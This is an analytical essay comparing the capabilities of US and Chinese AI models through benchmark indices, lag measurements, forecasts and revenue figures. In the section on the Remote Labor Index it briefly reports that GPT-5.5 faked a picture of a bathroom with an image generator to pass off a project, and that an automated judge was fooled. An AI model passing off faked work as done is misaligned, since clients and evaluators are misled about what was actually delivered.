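A benchmark's slope is how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more ECI points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35. The same ECI gap therefore corresponds to different odds ratios on different benchmarks. In Epoch's September scores, GPT-5.5 is 9.4 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which multiplies the odds of success by about seven on ARC-AGI and about two on WeirdML.

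Models don't all have to take the same tests. If one model took tests A and B and another took B and C, their results on B link A to C. For the original version of the index, Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These links let the index compare models from 2023 with those from 2026, although the tests that challenged the older models have long been saturated.

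The data don't determine the scale's unit or zero point, so Epoch AI sets both by fixing the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Those two scores therefore have no margin of error, and every other model's margin shows the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

CAISI fixes the weight of each domain, but ECI's weights depend largely on which results Epoch has collected. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones would give it double weight. They also think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. DeepSeek V4 Pro was almost level with GPT-5.5 in CAISI's mathematics tests, so that emphasis may be one reason why ECI rates the Chinese models more favourably than CAISI does.

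Since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the top ECI score has risen in a nearly straight line by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. Before that, it rose by six points a year. Epoch AI doesn't use release dates to calculate the scores, so the method doesn't force the trend to be straight.

The straight line depends on the assumed S-shaped curve between capability and score, and on each benchmark having the same slope throughout. A different curve could bend the line upwards or downwards without changing the order of the models. The line also depends on the few models that link old tests to new ones. Ho and colleagues suspect that their estimates overstate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because hardly any models have done well on them yet.

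Ho and colleagues found that capability rises in step with the logarithm of METR's time horizon (R² = 0.85). By their estimate, the length of task a model can complete doubles roughly every 4.5 ECI points. A steady lead of eight points would mean that the best US model could complete tasks about 3.5 times as long as the best Chinese model could, while the difference in hours kept growing.

Capability also seems to rise with the logarithm of training compute. Within three families of Meta's Llama models, where the training methods stayed the same, Ho and colleagues estimated an average gain of 0.168 of their original units for each one-unit rise in the natural logarithm of compute. Ten times the compute would therefore add about 9 ECI points, with a range of 7 to 11 across the three families. If this relationship holds for newer models, the US lead in ECI should stay constant when the US advantage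 in effective compute is constant and grow when that advantage grows. ECI would then behave like nines of reliability, which also have no ceiling.

Arena and ECI can be compared roughly using *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how far the models tested in academic papers trail the best ones available. It matched a gap of 12 ECI points to one of about 95 Arena points because the same share of papers had gaps smaller than each. At that rate, the US lead of 39 Arena points in March 2026 would be about five ECI points, but the lead on ECI was about ten for most of that month. One possible reason is that Chinese models are relatively good at winning votes. Another is that Epoch's scores don't include Dola-Seed 2.0 Preview, the best Chinese model on Arena.

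### The dispute over CAISI's chart

With its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI published a chart of the best US and Chinese models over time, based on 35 models and 16 benchmarks. It drew a straight line through each country's frontier models, and the gap between the lines widens over time. CAISI is more cautious in the accompanying text, saying only that the US frontier "tends to lead the PRC frontier by roughly 8 months".

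Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, read the chart as showing a growing gap, which they dispute. They argue that three tests account for the huge difference in Elo: the hacking test, where CAISI ran DeepSeek on only part and estimated the rest; PortBench, which is private; and ARC-AGI-2, which CAISI scored differently from the public leaderboard.

The comparison with Claude Opus 4.6 supports Brand and Lambert. DeepSeek beat Opus on four of the nine tests and was close behind on two more, yet its rating is 199 points lower, so its odds of solving a given task are about a third as high. Nearly all of that deficit must come from the three tests they name. However, those three include the two that CAISI describes as uncontaminated, and CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results. People who distrust scores on public tests would want the private ones to count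 heavily.

Brand and Lambert also object to how CAISI ran the models. For tasks that involve writing and running code, it gave every model the same simple software and a fixed budget, whereas developers train their models to work with more elaborate tools such as Claude Code. The results can therefore understate what models can do. For example, they note that developers had already used AI to move Bun, a large software project, to another programming language, changing a million lines of code.

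CAISI used identical conditions to make the results comparable. That is reasonable for comparing the models themselves, but a government that wants to know what a rival could achieve should let each model use the tools that suit it best. It isn't clear which country's models would gain more from this. Brand thinks the true gap between the best open models and the closed ones is smaller than Lambert thinks it is, although both consider the benchmarks imperfect.

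Another difficulty is that CAISI and Epoch both reduce a model to one number. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham, who found a second pattern in benchmark scores besides general ability. He called it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models tend to be strong at coding but weak at mathematics and at interpreting images. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates four abilities for each model. The US lead could widen in one ability and narrow in another, and its trend in the overall score would depend on the weight given to each.

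Ho and colleagues' statistical model, which gives each AI model a single ability number, still accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. In a report for NIST, the standards agency to which CAISI belongs, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that explicit statistical models make benchmarking more accurate and reliable. A plain average also assumes that one number is enough, but less explicitly.

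The slope of the Chinese line is less certain than its height, because only frontier models count towards it and a single one can tilt it. Suppose a line is fitted to five models released at equal intervals. If the tests underrate the last model by 100 points, the line rises 80 points less from beginning to end. With ten models, it rises 49 points less. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the best Chinese model CAISI had tested, but Epoch scores it slightly below Kimi K2.6, which came out four days earlier. If CAISI's tests are unusually hard on DeepSeek, or if a stronger Chinese model went untested, CAISI's trend lines would overstate how fast the US lead is growing.

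Brand and Lambert cite ECI as evidence against a growing gap. They say that open models have stayed roughly three to seven months behind closed ones on that index since DeepSeek-R1. But the lag could change considerably within that range. The September scores show the following gaps, in points, between the best US and Chinese models.

| Date | US lead in ECI points |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2025 | 3.0 |
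| 1 May 2025 | 7.3 |
| 1 August 2025 | 2.7 |
| 1 November 2025 | 5.3 |
| 1 February 2026 | 6.9 |
| 1 May 2026 | 10.7 |
| 1 August 2026 | 5.2 |

The ECI gap was also growing up to May 2026, when CAISI published its chart. A straight line fitted to the first six figures rises by 1.1 points a quarter, so the widening gap in CAISI's chart was not just a result of its private tests. But by August two Chinese releases, Qwen3.7-Max and Kimi K3, had halved the ECI gap. With the August figure included, the line rises by only 0.6 points a quarter. The series also starts just after the release of DeepSeek-R1. On 19 January 2025, the day before that release, the US lead was 9.6 points, almost as large as in May 2026.

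## The lag in months

CAISI's chart shows the US lead growing in points, and Brand and Lambert answer that open models have stayed roughly three to seven months behind closed ones. Both can be right, because the lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, however many points the leader has gained since. Measuring the lead in months also means analysts don't have to decide how much a point is worth. But the number of months depends on which tests they use, how they treat the time between releases, and which date they give each model.

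### Starting and stopping the clock

For a single test, U(t) is the best US score by date t, and C(t) is the best Chinese score by then. The backward-looking lag on date t is the time since the best US score was last at or below C(t). The forward-looking lag is the time from t until the best Chinese score reaches U(t).

The threshold method measures these delays one score at a time. The analyst chooses a score and measures the time between the first US model to reach it and the first Chinese model to do so. In Epoch AI's September scores, for example, OpenAI's o3 took the US past 147 points on 16 April 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took China past 147 on 27 January 2026. That delay of 9.4 months was the forward-looking lag on the day o3 came out. The delay for 148 points was only 5.7 months, because the US did not reach that score until GPT-5 in August 2025, and Kimi K2.5 was also the first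 Chinese model to reach it.

Other lags have not ended yet. No Chinese model in the September scores had reached 158 points, which GPT-5.4 Pro passed on 5 March. An analyst who averages only the completed lags will tend to underestimate the typical lag, because the longest ones are the most likely to be unfinished.

*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) compared open and closed models on WeirdML, a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks. Open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. OpenAI's o1-preview then scored much higher in September 2024, and the main result was that open models had still not matched it 11 months later. The tentative conclusion was that the gap was not shrinking. On Epoch's index, by contrast, the open model DeepSeek-R1 passed o1-preview after four months.

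### Why rescaling a test leaves the lag alone

Suppose someone rescales a test with a function g that always gives higher scores higher numbers. Then

U(s) ≤ C(t) exactly when g(U(s)) ≤ g(C(t)).

The rescaling therefore doesn't change the dates s when the US frontier was at or below China's present level. The backward-looking lag is the time since the latest of those dates, so it doesn't change either. The same argument applies to the forward-looking lag, which depends on the date when C first reaches U(t).

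A ceiling on a test does not by itself shorten the lag in months. If the leader scores 98% and the follower 97%, the score gap is only one point, but the leader may have passed 97% a year ago. Such a lag is hard to measure because a one-point difference could easily be luck.

The proof covers each clock separately, not averages across clocks. If an analyst sets thresholds every five points and averages the delays, changing the scale can change the average, because thresholds that are evenly spaced on one scale are unevenly spaced on another. The proof also assumes exact ties. Epoch counts two models as equal in its comparison of the US and China if their scores are within one point, and stretching the scale would change which models are that close.

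Combining tests into an index causes a bigger problem, because the lag then depends on the scale and weight of each test. Suppose the best US model, released in July, scores 60 on both of two tests, and a Chinese model released in December scores 70 on the first and 45 on the second. On a simple average, the US model leads by 60 to 57.5. If earlier US models all scored below 57.5, the Chinese model is five months behind. If the first test counts double, the Chinese average rises to 61.7 and the lag disappears. Multiplying all the scores on the first test by two before averaging would have the same effect. Neither change alters the lag on the individual tests.

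That is how DeepSeek V4 Pro could be about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek reported and about eight months behind on CAISI's. Rescaling a single test could not have produced the six-month difference.

### Epoch AI's two lags

Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have lagged US models by an average of seven months since 2023. For each day with scores for both countries, it takes the best Chinese model available and finds when the leading US model was last at or below the same level, give or take one ECI point. It leaves out the first model from each country because neither was likely to have been at the true frontier.

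Epoch measures the lag daily, so it grows by a day for each day without a sufficiently good Chinese release, then drops suddenly when one arrives. It reached its maximum of 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, and its minimum was four months. The scores behind these figures end in December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet passed o3.

Epoch also estimates how far open models lag behind closed ones. In October 2025 it put the average lag since January 2023 at three months. Its estimate for 1 January to 28 May 2026 is four months in time and 8 points on the ECI.

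The lag of open models behind closed ones differs from the lag of Chinese models behind American ones, although the two comparisons now overlap a good deal. Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed, such as Qwen3-Max, and American companies release some open ones. The difference between the two lags was large in 2024. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that the American company Meta released in July of that year, was slightly ahead of GPT-4o, which had come out two months earlier. The best Chinese model at the time was only about level with the original GPT-4, which was 16 months old. An average that starts in 2023 therefore gives a much shorter lag for open models than for Chinese ones.

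The rules for deciding when one model has caught up with another also differ. For its 2026 estimate of the open–closed lag, Epoch resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. It counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. An open model can therefore count as having caught up even if it is probably worse. If Epoch had required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag would have been six months instead of four.

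### Converting months into points

The score gap and the lag are linked by the speed of the frontier. If the backward-looking lag is λ, the US was at China's present level λ ago, so C(t) = U(t − λ). The score gap is then

U(t) − C(t) = U(t) − U(t − λ),

which is the number of points the US gained during the lag. That number is the length of the lag multiplied by the average speed of the US frontier over that time:

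score gap ≈ lag × speed of the frontier.

(The relation is approximate because models arrive in jumps and a Chinese score seldom matches an American one exactly.)

Before reasoning models arrived, the frontier advanced by 6 ECI points a year, so a seven-month lag would equal a gap of 3.5 points (7/12 × 6). Since then it has advanced by 14 points a year, and the same lag would equal about 8 points (7/12 × 14). If the lag had stayed at seven months throughout, the US lead in points would have more than doubled.

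The actual lag varied. The 14-month lag in May 2024 equals about 7 points at the old rate of progress, while a seven-month lag equals about 8 points at the new, faster rate. China could therefore have halved its lag since May 2024 without reducing the gap in points.

Epoch's figures for open models don't seem to fit the formula. At 14 points a year, a lag of four months should give a gap of 4.7 points, but Epoch reports 8, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. The frontier would have to rise by 24 points a year to gain 8 points in four months. In the scores Epoch used, however, it rose by only about 13 points a year, from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 159.35 with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026.

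The mismatch arises mainly because the lenient rule for catching up gives open models the benefit of the doubt, and Epoch applies it when calculating the lag in months but not the gap in points. Under the strict rule, the lag is six months, which implies a gap of 7 points at the usual speed, and rounding could account for the remaining point. The lenient rule takes two months off the lag, which is equivalent to giving the open models a little over two points. Converting the four months into points, or the 8 points into months, therefore produces a large error.

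The next table applies both sides of the formula to leading Chinese releases, using the September scores. The shorter lag runs from the first US model to score higher than the Chinese model, and the longer lag from the US record-holder that scored just below the Chinese model.

| Chinese model | Release | Lag in months | Gap in ECI points that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 1.1 to 4.3 | 3.0 |
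| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 3.3 to 3.8 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 7.5 to 8.0 | 6.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.7 to 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 5.0 to 6.4 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 5.2 to 6.0 | 8.2 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 | 5.2 |

Between DeepSeek-V3.2 in December and Qwen3.7-Max in May, China's lag in months fell by more than a quarter, but the gap in points rose by almost a quarter. The US frontier had gained 6 points in the seven and a half months before DeepSeek-V3.2 and almost 9 in the six months before Qwen3.7-Max, so each month of lag amounted to more points in May than in December.

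If the ratio of US to Chinese effective compute were constant, the gap on Epoch's index should be constant too, and the lag in months should shrink as progress sped up. If the gap had stayed at 3.5 points when the frontier went from 6 points a year to 14, the lag would have fallen from seven months to three. A steady lag while the frontier accelerates therefore suggests that the US advantage in effective compute has grown. That advantage includes better methods, so it could have grown without any change in the number of chips.

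### Kimi K3, from zero to more than seven months behind

When Kimi K3 came out in July, the blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) worked out the model's lag on several measures. The next table gives the results, including the front-end coding ranking that Axios also reported.

| Measure | How far behind K3 was on release |
|---|---|
| Arena, front-end coding | not behind |
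| Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| FrontierMath | more than 7 months |

On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 scored between two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, which had come out 49 and 37 days earlier. On FrontierMath, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

K3 looked stronger still in Moonshot's own results, which covered 35 benchmarks. It beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested either vision or work as an agent. As scaling01 points out, none tested hacking or the handling of very long documents, and they included little serious mathematics. The Artificial Analysis index also gave most of its weight to agents and fairly short programming tasks at the time, so scaling01 treats that index as a measure of everyday usefulness and prefers Epoch's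 index for general capability.

Epoch had not yet given K3 an official score, so scaling01 estimated one in two ways. A formula for converting Artificial Analysis scores gave 158.3, and the first few benchmark results gave 155.5. The second estimate looked more reliable, but Epoch's September score of 157.3 was closer to the first. The lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months did not change, because K3's score is still between those of GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March.

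Analysts can report either end of such a range or estimate a point within it. scaling01 placed K3 between its neighbours in proportion to their scores and got a lag of 5.3 months from the preliminary estimate. The same calculation with the September scores gives 4.9 months. Unlike the ends of the range, a point within it depends on the scale, because the calculation uses the distances between scores.

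Trend lines are another way to deal with the jumps between releases. scaling01 fitted a line to each country's best models and measured the horizontal distance between the lines, which gave lags of 2.9 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 6.1 months on Epoch's. Both are longer than the lags for K3 itself because K3 scored above the Chinese trend line. A trend line keeps one unusually good model from dominating the estimate, but it responds slowly to a real change of pace. The estimate also depends on the scale and the shape of the curve.

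The uncertainty in K3's score affects the lag more than the choice of a point within the range. The score's 90% confidence interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7. If we treat the US scores as exact, K3 is seven to eight months behind at the bottom of that interval and about three to four at the top. The lag then grew because no Chinese model in Epoch's data had beaten K3 by 1 September. By that date, almost six months had passed since GPT-5.4 Pro exceeded the score K3 later reached.

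UK AISI and CAISI updated their official assessment of K3 in August, but it covers only hacking and includes no estimate of the lag in months. K3's overall score for cyber capability is less certain than the other models' scores because it came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

### Looking forward to Mythos Preview

Scaling01 also asked how long China would need to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations on 7 April 2026 but did not release to the public. Epoch had no score for the model, so scaling01 took the score Anthropic had published on its own version of the index and converted it to about 161 points, with a 90% interval of 158 to 166.

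The trend line for all leading Chinese models reaches 161 on 7 March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview. The line for Moonshot alone reaches it on 23 December 2026 and the line for Z.ai on 31 December, for forward-looking lags of 8.6 and 8.8 months respectively. The uncertainty intervals around these lags are wide. For the national trend, the 90% band runs from 8.7 to 14.4 months, even if the estimate for Mythos Preview is exactly right.

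A rough calculation gives a similar answer. The forward-looking lag is the score gap divided by the follower's yearly gain in points. On 7 April, the best Chinese model had 150.9 points in the September scores, about ten fewer than Mythos Preview. Moonshot's models were improving by 13.8 points a year. At that rate, gaining ten points would take just under nine months.

The forward-looking lag of roughly nine to 11 months is about twice K3's backward-looking lag, but much of that difference comes from the choice of models. The backward-looking figure measures how much earlier US companies had a public model as good as K3, while the forward-looking figure starts from a stronger American model that the public could not use. Differences in speed also contribute. If the follower improves more slowly than the leader did over the same range, the forward-looking lag will be longer even when both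 figures concern the same models.

A backward-looking lag is also not affected by the leader's progress since it passed the follower's level. Mythos Preview does not change K3's lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, and neither would a model twice as good. If US progress suddenly doubled in speed, the score gap would reflect it at once. The backward-looking lag would start to change only when China reached the scores that the US had passed at the new speed, and it would then grow if China had kept to its old pace.

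### Release dates and unreleased models

Lags use release dates because these are public, but developers have a model before they release it. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before its announcement on 7 April, though Scaling01 notes that it may not have been the version announced. The first public model above 161 points in the September scores was GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April. The lag at 161 points could therefore start on 24 February, 7 April or 23 April, depending on whether it measures what a company had, what it gave to selected users, or what anyone could buy. The choice changes the eventual lag by up to two months.

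The difference was larger for o3. Epoch's data give 20 December 2024 as its publication date and 16 April 2025 as its release date. DeepSeek-V3.2, which did not quite match o3, came out seven and a half months after o3's release but more than 11 months after its publication. OpenAI may have improved o3 between publication and release, so the longer figure could overstate how early OpenAI had those abilities.

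Analysts often have to choose whether the lag ends when a Chinese company offers a model through its own service or when it lets people download the weights. For K3, Moonshot planned to leave 11 days between the two. In October, Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open-weight model before Moonshot had released its weights. The earlier date is the better measure of Chinese capability, but a company that wants to run the model on its own computers has to wait for the weights.

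The lag between release dates would equal the lag between completion dates if developers in both countries held models back for the same length of time. Scaling01 suspects that American companies wait longer because they do more safety testing and face uncertain rules for releasing the most capable models, and suggests that the testing alone might add a month to the true lag. Epoch warns that it may understate the gap between open and closed models because of unreleased models. Nobody can say how large the correction should be without completion dates for Chinese models.

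Unreleased models also affect estimates of how fast labs improve. scaling01 estimates that Anthropic improves by 25 points a year if Mythos Preview is included and 18 if it isn't. Since the score gap is the lag multiplied by the speed of improvement, analysts who agree on the lag in months could still disagree considerably about the score gap.

### The forecast for 3 December 2026

In mid-2026, Jamie Dborin, a founder of the company Doubleword, plotted how many months open models trailed closed ones on the Artificial Analysis index (*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, 2026). The lag had been shrinking since about summer 2024, and a straight line through it, extended forward, reached zero around 3 December 2026.

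Despite the title, Dborin put little trust in this forecast. He repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks that Artificial Analysis had run, and the average lag was almost flat at just under five months. Open models had gone from 15 months behind in coding to only a month or two, but on most of the other tests the lag had grown moderately. Coding probably accounted for much of the rapid narrowing on the main index.

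Scaling01's forecasts for the US and China also depended on the index. Its trend lines showed Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on Epoch's index.

Nathan Lambert had expected much less change. In February, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that a new open model sets off talk of a closing gap every four to six months, but that the lag was holding steady at about six months. He thought the best open models would most likely stay six to nine months behind. Even that surprised him, because the leading American companies have far more resources and many experts had expected them to pull away.

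On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Kimi's lag of about three months was well below Lambert's range.

This is only a rough test of either forecast. Artificial Analysis had changed the tests in its index in October, so the series Dborin extrapolated no longer existed in the same form. At the same time, the company launched a separate Progress Index, which tracks capability over time on one continuous scale and should suit such comparisons better. Lambert had also warned that public benchmarks are easier to prepare for than the work that matters to users, and that the leading US companies know better which abilities that work requires. If he is right, the best open model was more than 93 days behind in practice.

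## Economic value

Lambert warned that public tests may miss the work that matters to users. Money is one way to measure that work, because customers pay for what a model does for them, whatever its test score. But expressing the US lead in dollars requires a value function, a rule for how much a given level of capability is worth to a user. Fogelson and colleagues call this a utility function and note that it can differ between users, tasks and fields.

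### Three shapes of value

Suppose the best US model's time horizon is ten hours and the best Chinese model's is five, so the US model can finish tasks twice as long.

A customer with many six-minute jobs might gain $1,000 a month from a model that does them all correctly. If a model with a horizon of h hours completes a job of t hours with probability h ÷ (h + t), the US model gets 99% of the jobs right and the Chinese model 98%. The US model is therefore worth $990 a month and the Chinese model $980. Value levels off because both models already do nearly all of these jobs correctly.

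Another customer always has longer jobs waiting, and gains $100 for every hour of work that a model can take on in one go. The US model is worth $1,000 to this customer and the Chinese model $500.

In a third market, buyers spend $1,000 between them and mostly choose the better product. If each model's share of the spending is proportional to the fourth power of its horizon, the US model earns 2⁴, or 16, times as much as the Chinese one. (The fourth power is invented. A higher power would give the leader nearly everything.)

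| How value depends on capability | US model | Chinese model | Gap | Gap after both horizons double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off | $990 | $980 | $10 | $5 |
| Proportional to job length | $1,000 | $500 | $500 | $1,000 |
| Goes mostly to the best product | $941 | $59 | $882 | $882 |

Depending on the measure of economic value, the gap between the same two models is negligible, proportional to their difference in capability, or very large. The measure also determines whether the gap shrinks, grows or stays the same if both models then improve at the same rate.

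The result in the first row depends on how easy the jobs are. If they took five hours instead of six minutes, the models would be worth $667 and $500 under the same formula, a gap of $167. A customer whose work is still hard for the leading model has good reason to pay for the better one, even though the value of that work is capped.

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the third row with a government contract that goes to whichever model performs best. Such rewards don't fit the paper's division into meek and mighty measures, because each developer's reward depends on its rivals' capabilities as well as its own. A leader could keep winning every contract while its advantage in capability shrank almost to nothing.

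Value to the customer also differs from revenue to the developer. The customer with six-minute jobs would pay at most $10 more for the US model than for the Chinese one. If the Chinese model costs $50, the US developer can charge that customer up to $60, but it can charge the customer with long jobs up to $550. If it charges everyone $200, it will lose the first customer and keep the second. It may then earn most of the revenue while the Chinese model does most of the jobs.

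### Results on paid work

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to measuring value directly. Its 240 projects are real commissions completed by freelancers on the platform Upwork, including product designs, animations, floor plans and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the freelancers took 11.5 hours on the median project and charged $200. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. A model's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

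The best score on the index was 2.5% when it started. It rose to 15.8% by July 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and to 41.3% in November, with Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists scores of 21.3% for the company's Opus 5.5, 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1.

Neither the July leaderboard nor Anthropic's table has a score for any Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek or Qwen model, so the most realistic test of paid work gives no figure for the gap between the United States and China.

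Human grading is slow and expensive, but hard to replace. The Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with Scale Labs, built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. In one case GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and the fake was obvious only to someone who opened the 3D model. The automated judge still put the models in roughly the right order, so it could probably show whether a Chinese model trailed an American one, but not how much paid work either could do.

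The Center for AI Safety also found that success rates were no lower on projects that take people longer. Models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly, but they can do in minutes some art and coding that takes people hours. Job length, as in the second row of the table, is therefore a poor measure of how much freelance work a model can take on. Scale Labs also adds up the prices of the projects a model completes, which is a better measure. This total can differ from the success rate because a few expensive projects raise the average price to about $630.

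A gap in success rates matters most around the point where AI becomes cheaper than people. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project and Opus 4.8, which had a success rate of 8.3%, up to $50. If both had spent the full amount every time, each accepted project would have cost about $950 with Fable 5 and $600 with Opus 4.8. So Fable 5 could have cost more per accepted project than Opus 4.8 or the average freelancer, despite its higher success rate. With Fable 5.2's success rate and the same $150 per project, the cost would be about $360. These figures are upper limits on spending, but they leave out the client's time checking and rejecting bad work.

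Chinese models do appear on two other tests of professional work. OpenAI's GDPval is a set of tasks from 44 occupations, such as drawing up a stage plan for a touring band. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses blind comparisons of models' work on these tasks to give each model an Elo rating. In late November, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 1,856. The 10-point difference is well within the margins of error and implies that Claude's work would win 51% of comparisons with Kimi's.

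The other test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase*, uses long office projects. In early December, Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked first on version 1.1 with 1,811 points, and the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen4 Max, scored 1,685.

In July the two tests had shown the opposite pattern. Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 points on GDPval-AA, with 1,760 to 1,668 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), but by only 31 points on AA-Briefcase, with 1,574 to 1,543 (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3*, 2026).

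| Test | US lead in July 2026 | US lead in late November or early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | 92 points | 10 points |
| AA-Briefcase | 31 points | 126 points |

In under five months, the US lead almost disappeared on one of Artificial Analysis's tests of office work and quadrupled on another. The company updated both tests during that time, and AA-Briefcase's tasks are private, so the changes in the gap may not come entirely from the models. But anyone who cited a single test as the trend in "economically valuable work" could have reported either result.

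These ratings also show only which model's work is better, and the better work may still be unusable. Claude Opus 5.5 leads GDPval-AA but satisfied the evaluators on only about a fifth of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Fable 5.2 succeeded on nearly twice as many, although it is 36 points below Opus 5.5 on GDPval-AA. Kimi K3.1 Pro's near tie with Opus 5.5 on GDPval-AA is therefore weak evidence of how Kimi would do on the Remote Labor Index.

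### Revenue

The gap in revenue is far larger than the gap on any of these tests. CAISI reports that Z.ai, the Beijing company behind GLM-5.2, had revenue of $105 million in 2025. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, 45% more than in the quarter before, according to *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026).

Those figures are for different years. But Anthropic's third-quarter revenue grew by 1,127% in a year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026* (2026), so it must have been about $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. That is 13 times Z.ai's revenue for all of 2025, or about 50 times its average quarterly revenue that year.

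A lag in capability can't easily explain a ratio of 50. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, or about 3.5-fold every six months on average. A company on the same path but six months behind would earn a little under a third as much as Anthropic, and one a year behind would earn about a twelfth.

The ratio also seems to be growing quickly. CAISI says Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022. If it doubles again in 2026, Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter will be more than 300 times Z.ai's average quarterly revenue for the year. Yet in June, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was only about six months behind the US frontier by CAISI's measure.

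The evidence is too thin to conclude that most of the money in this market goes to the best product, although it looks that way. Z.ai differs from Anthropic in its prices, its customers and how much it gives away, as well as in its models. It is also a small part of the Chinese industry. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) calls Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot "minor players" in a field that includes Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Those larger companies can use their models to improve their own shopping, video and messaging services, and the resulting income won't appear as sales of AI.

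In July Z.ai's market value was $65 billion, around 600 times its 2025 revenue, so investors evidently did not think its sales reflected its prospects. Anthropic's sales also don't measure its profit, since it made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, according to 24/7 Wall St.

Revenue affects future capability because it helps pay for compute. Fogelson and colleagues call it "a singularly important metric" because the leading companies can keep scaling up only if sales grow fast enough to justify the cost. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. It expects to incur about half of this by the end of 2030, an average of over $100 billion a year. That is more than its $81 billion run-rate, which is its recent sales scaled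 up to a full year.

The revenue gap between US and Chinese developers may be a better guide to how much compute each will be able to afford in a few years than to how good their models are now. It would overstate the future gap in compute if a Chinese developer could get funding from a wealthy parent company or the state instead of relying on its own customers.

### Why usage and revenue can move in opposite directions

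Chinese models do much better when analysts count usage instead of money. Gul reports that the phone maker Xiaomi released its first MiMo models in 2025, and within 12 months they processed nearly a fifth of all text on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026, and it was among the top three there by the end of the month.

A large share of usage can bring in little money. Suppose a developer handles a fifth of the tokens on a marketplace but charges a tenth as much per token as everyone else. Its share of the revenue is

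0.2 × 1 ÷ (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 10) ≈ 2.4%.

OpenRouter also covers only part of the market. Many companies buy directly from a developer or a cloud provider, and price-conscious customers who often switch models are probably more common on a marketplace than elsewhere.

Price seems to be the main attraction of Chinese models. Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) summarises an August Bloomberg analysis, which found that the best US systems still did better on benchmarks, but Chinese labs were increasingly winning customers worldwide because they charged less. Winning customers was expensive, though, and Alibaba's earnings fell that quarter as it invested heavily in AI.

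A price cut can raise usage and lower revenue without any change in the model. DeepSeek permanently cut the price of V4 Pro by three quarters on 22 May, according to Codersera's *Kimi K2.6 vs DeepSeek V4 vs GLM-5.1* (2026). It would have to sell four times as many tokens to bring in the same revenue.

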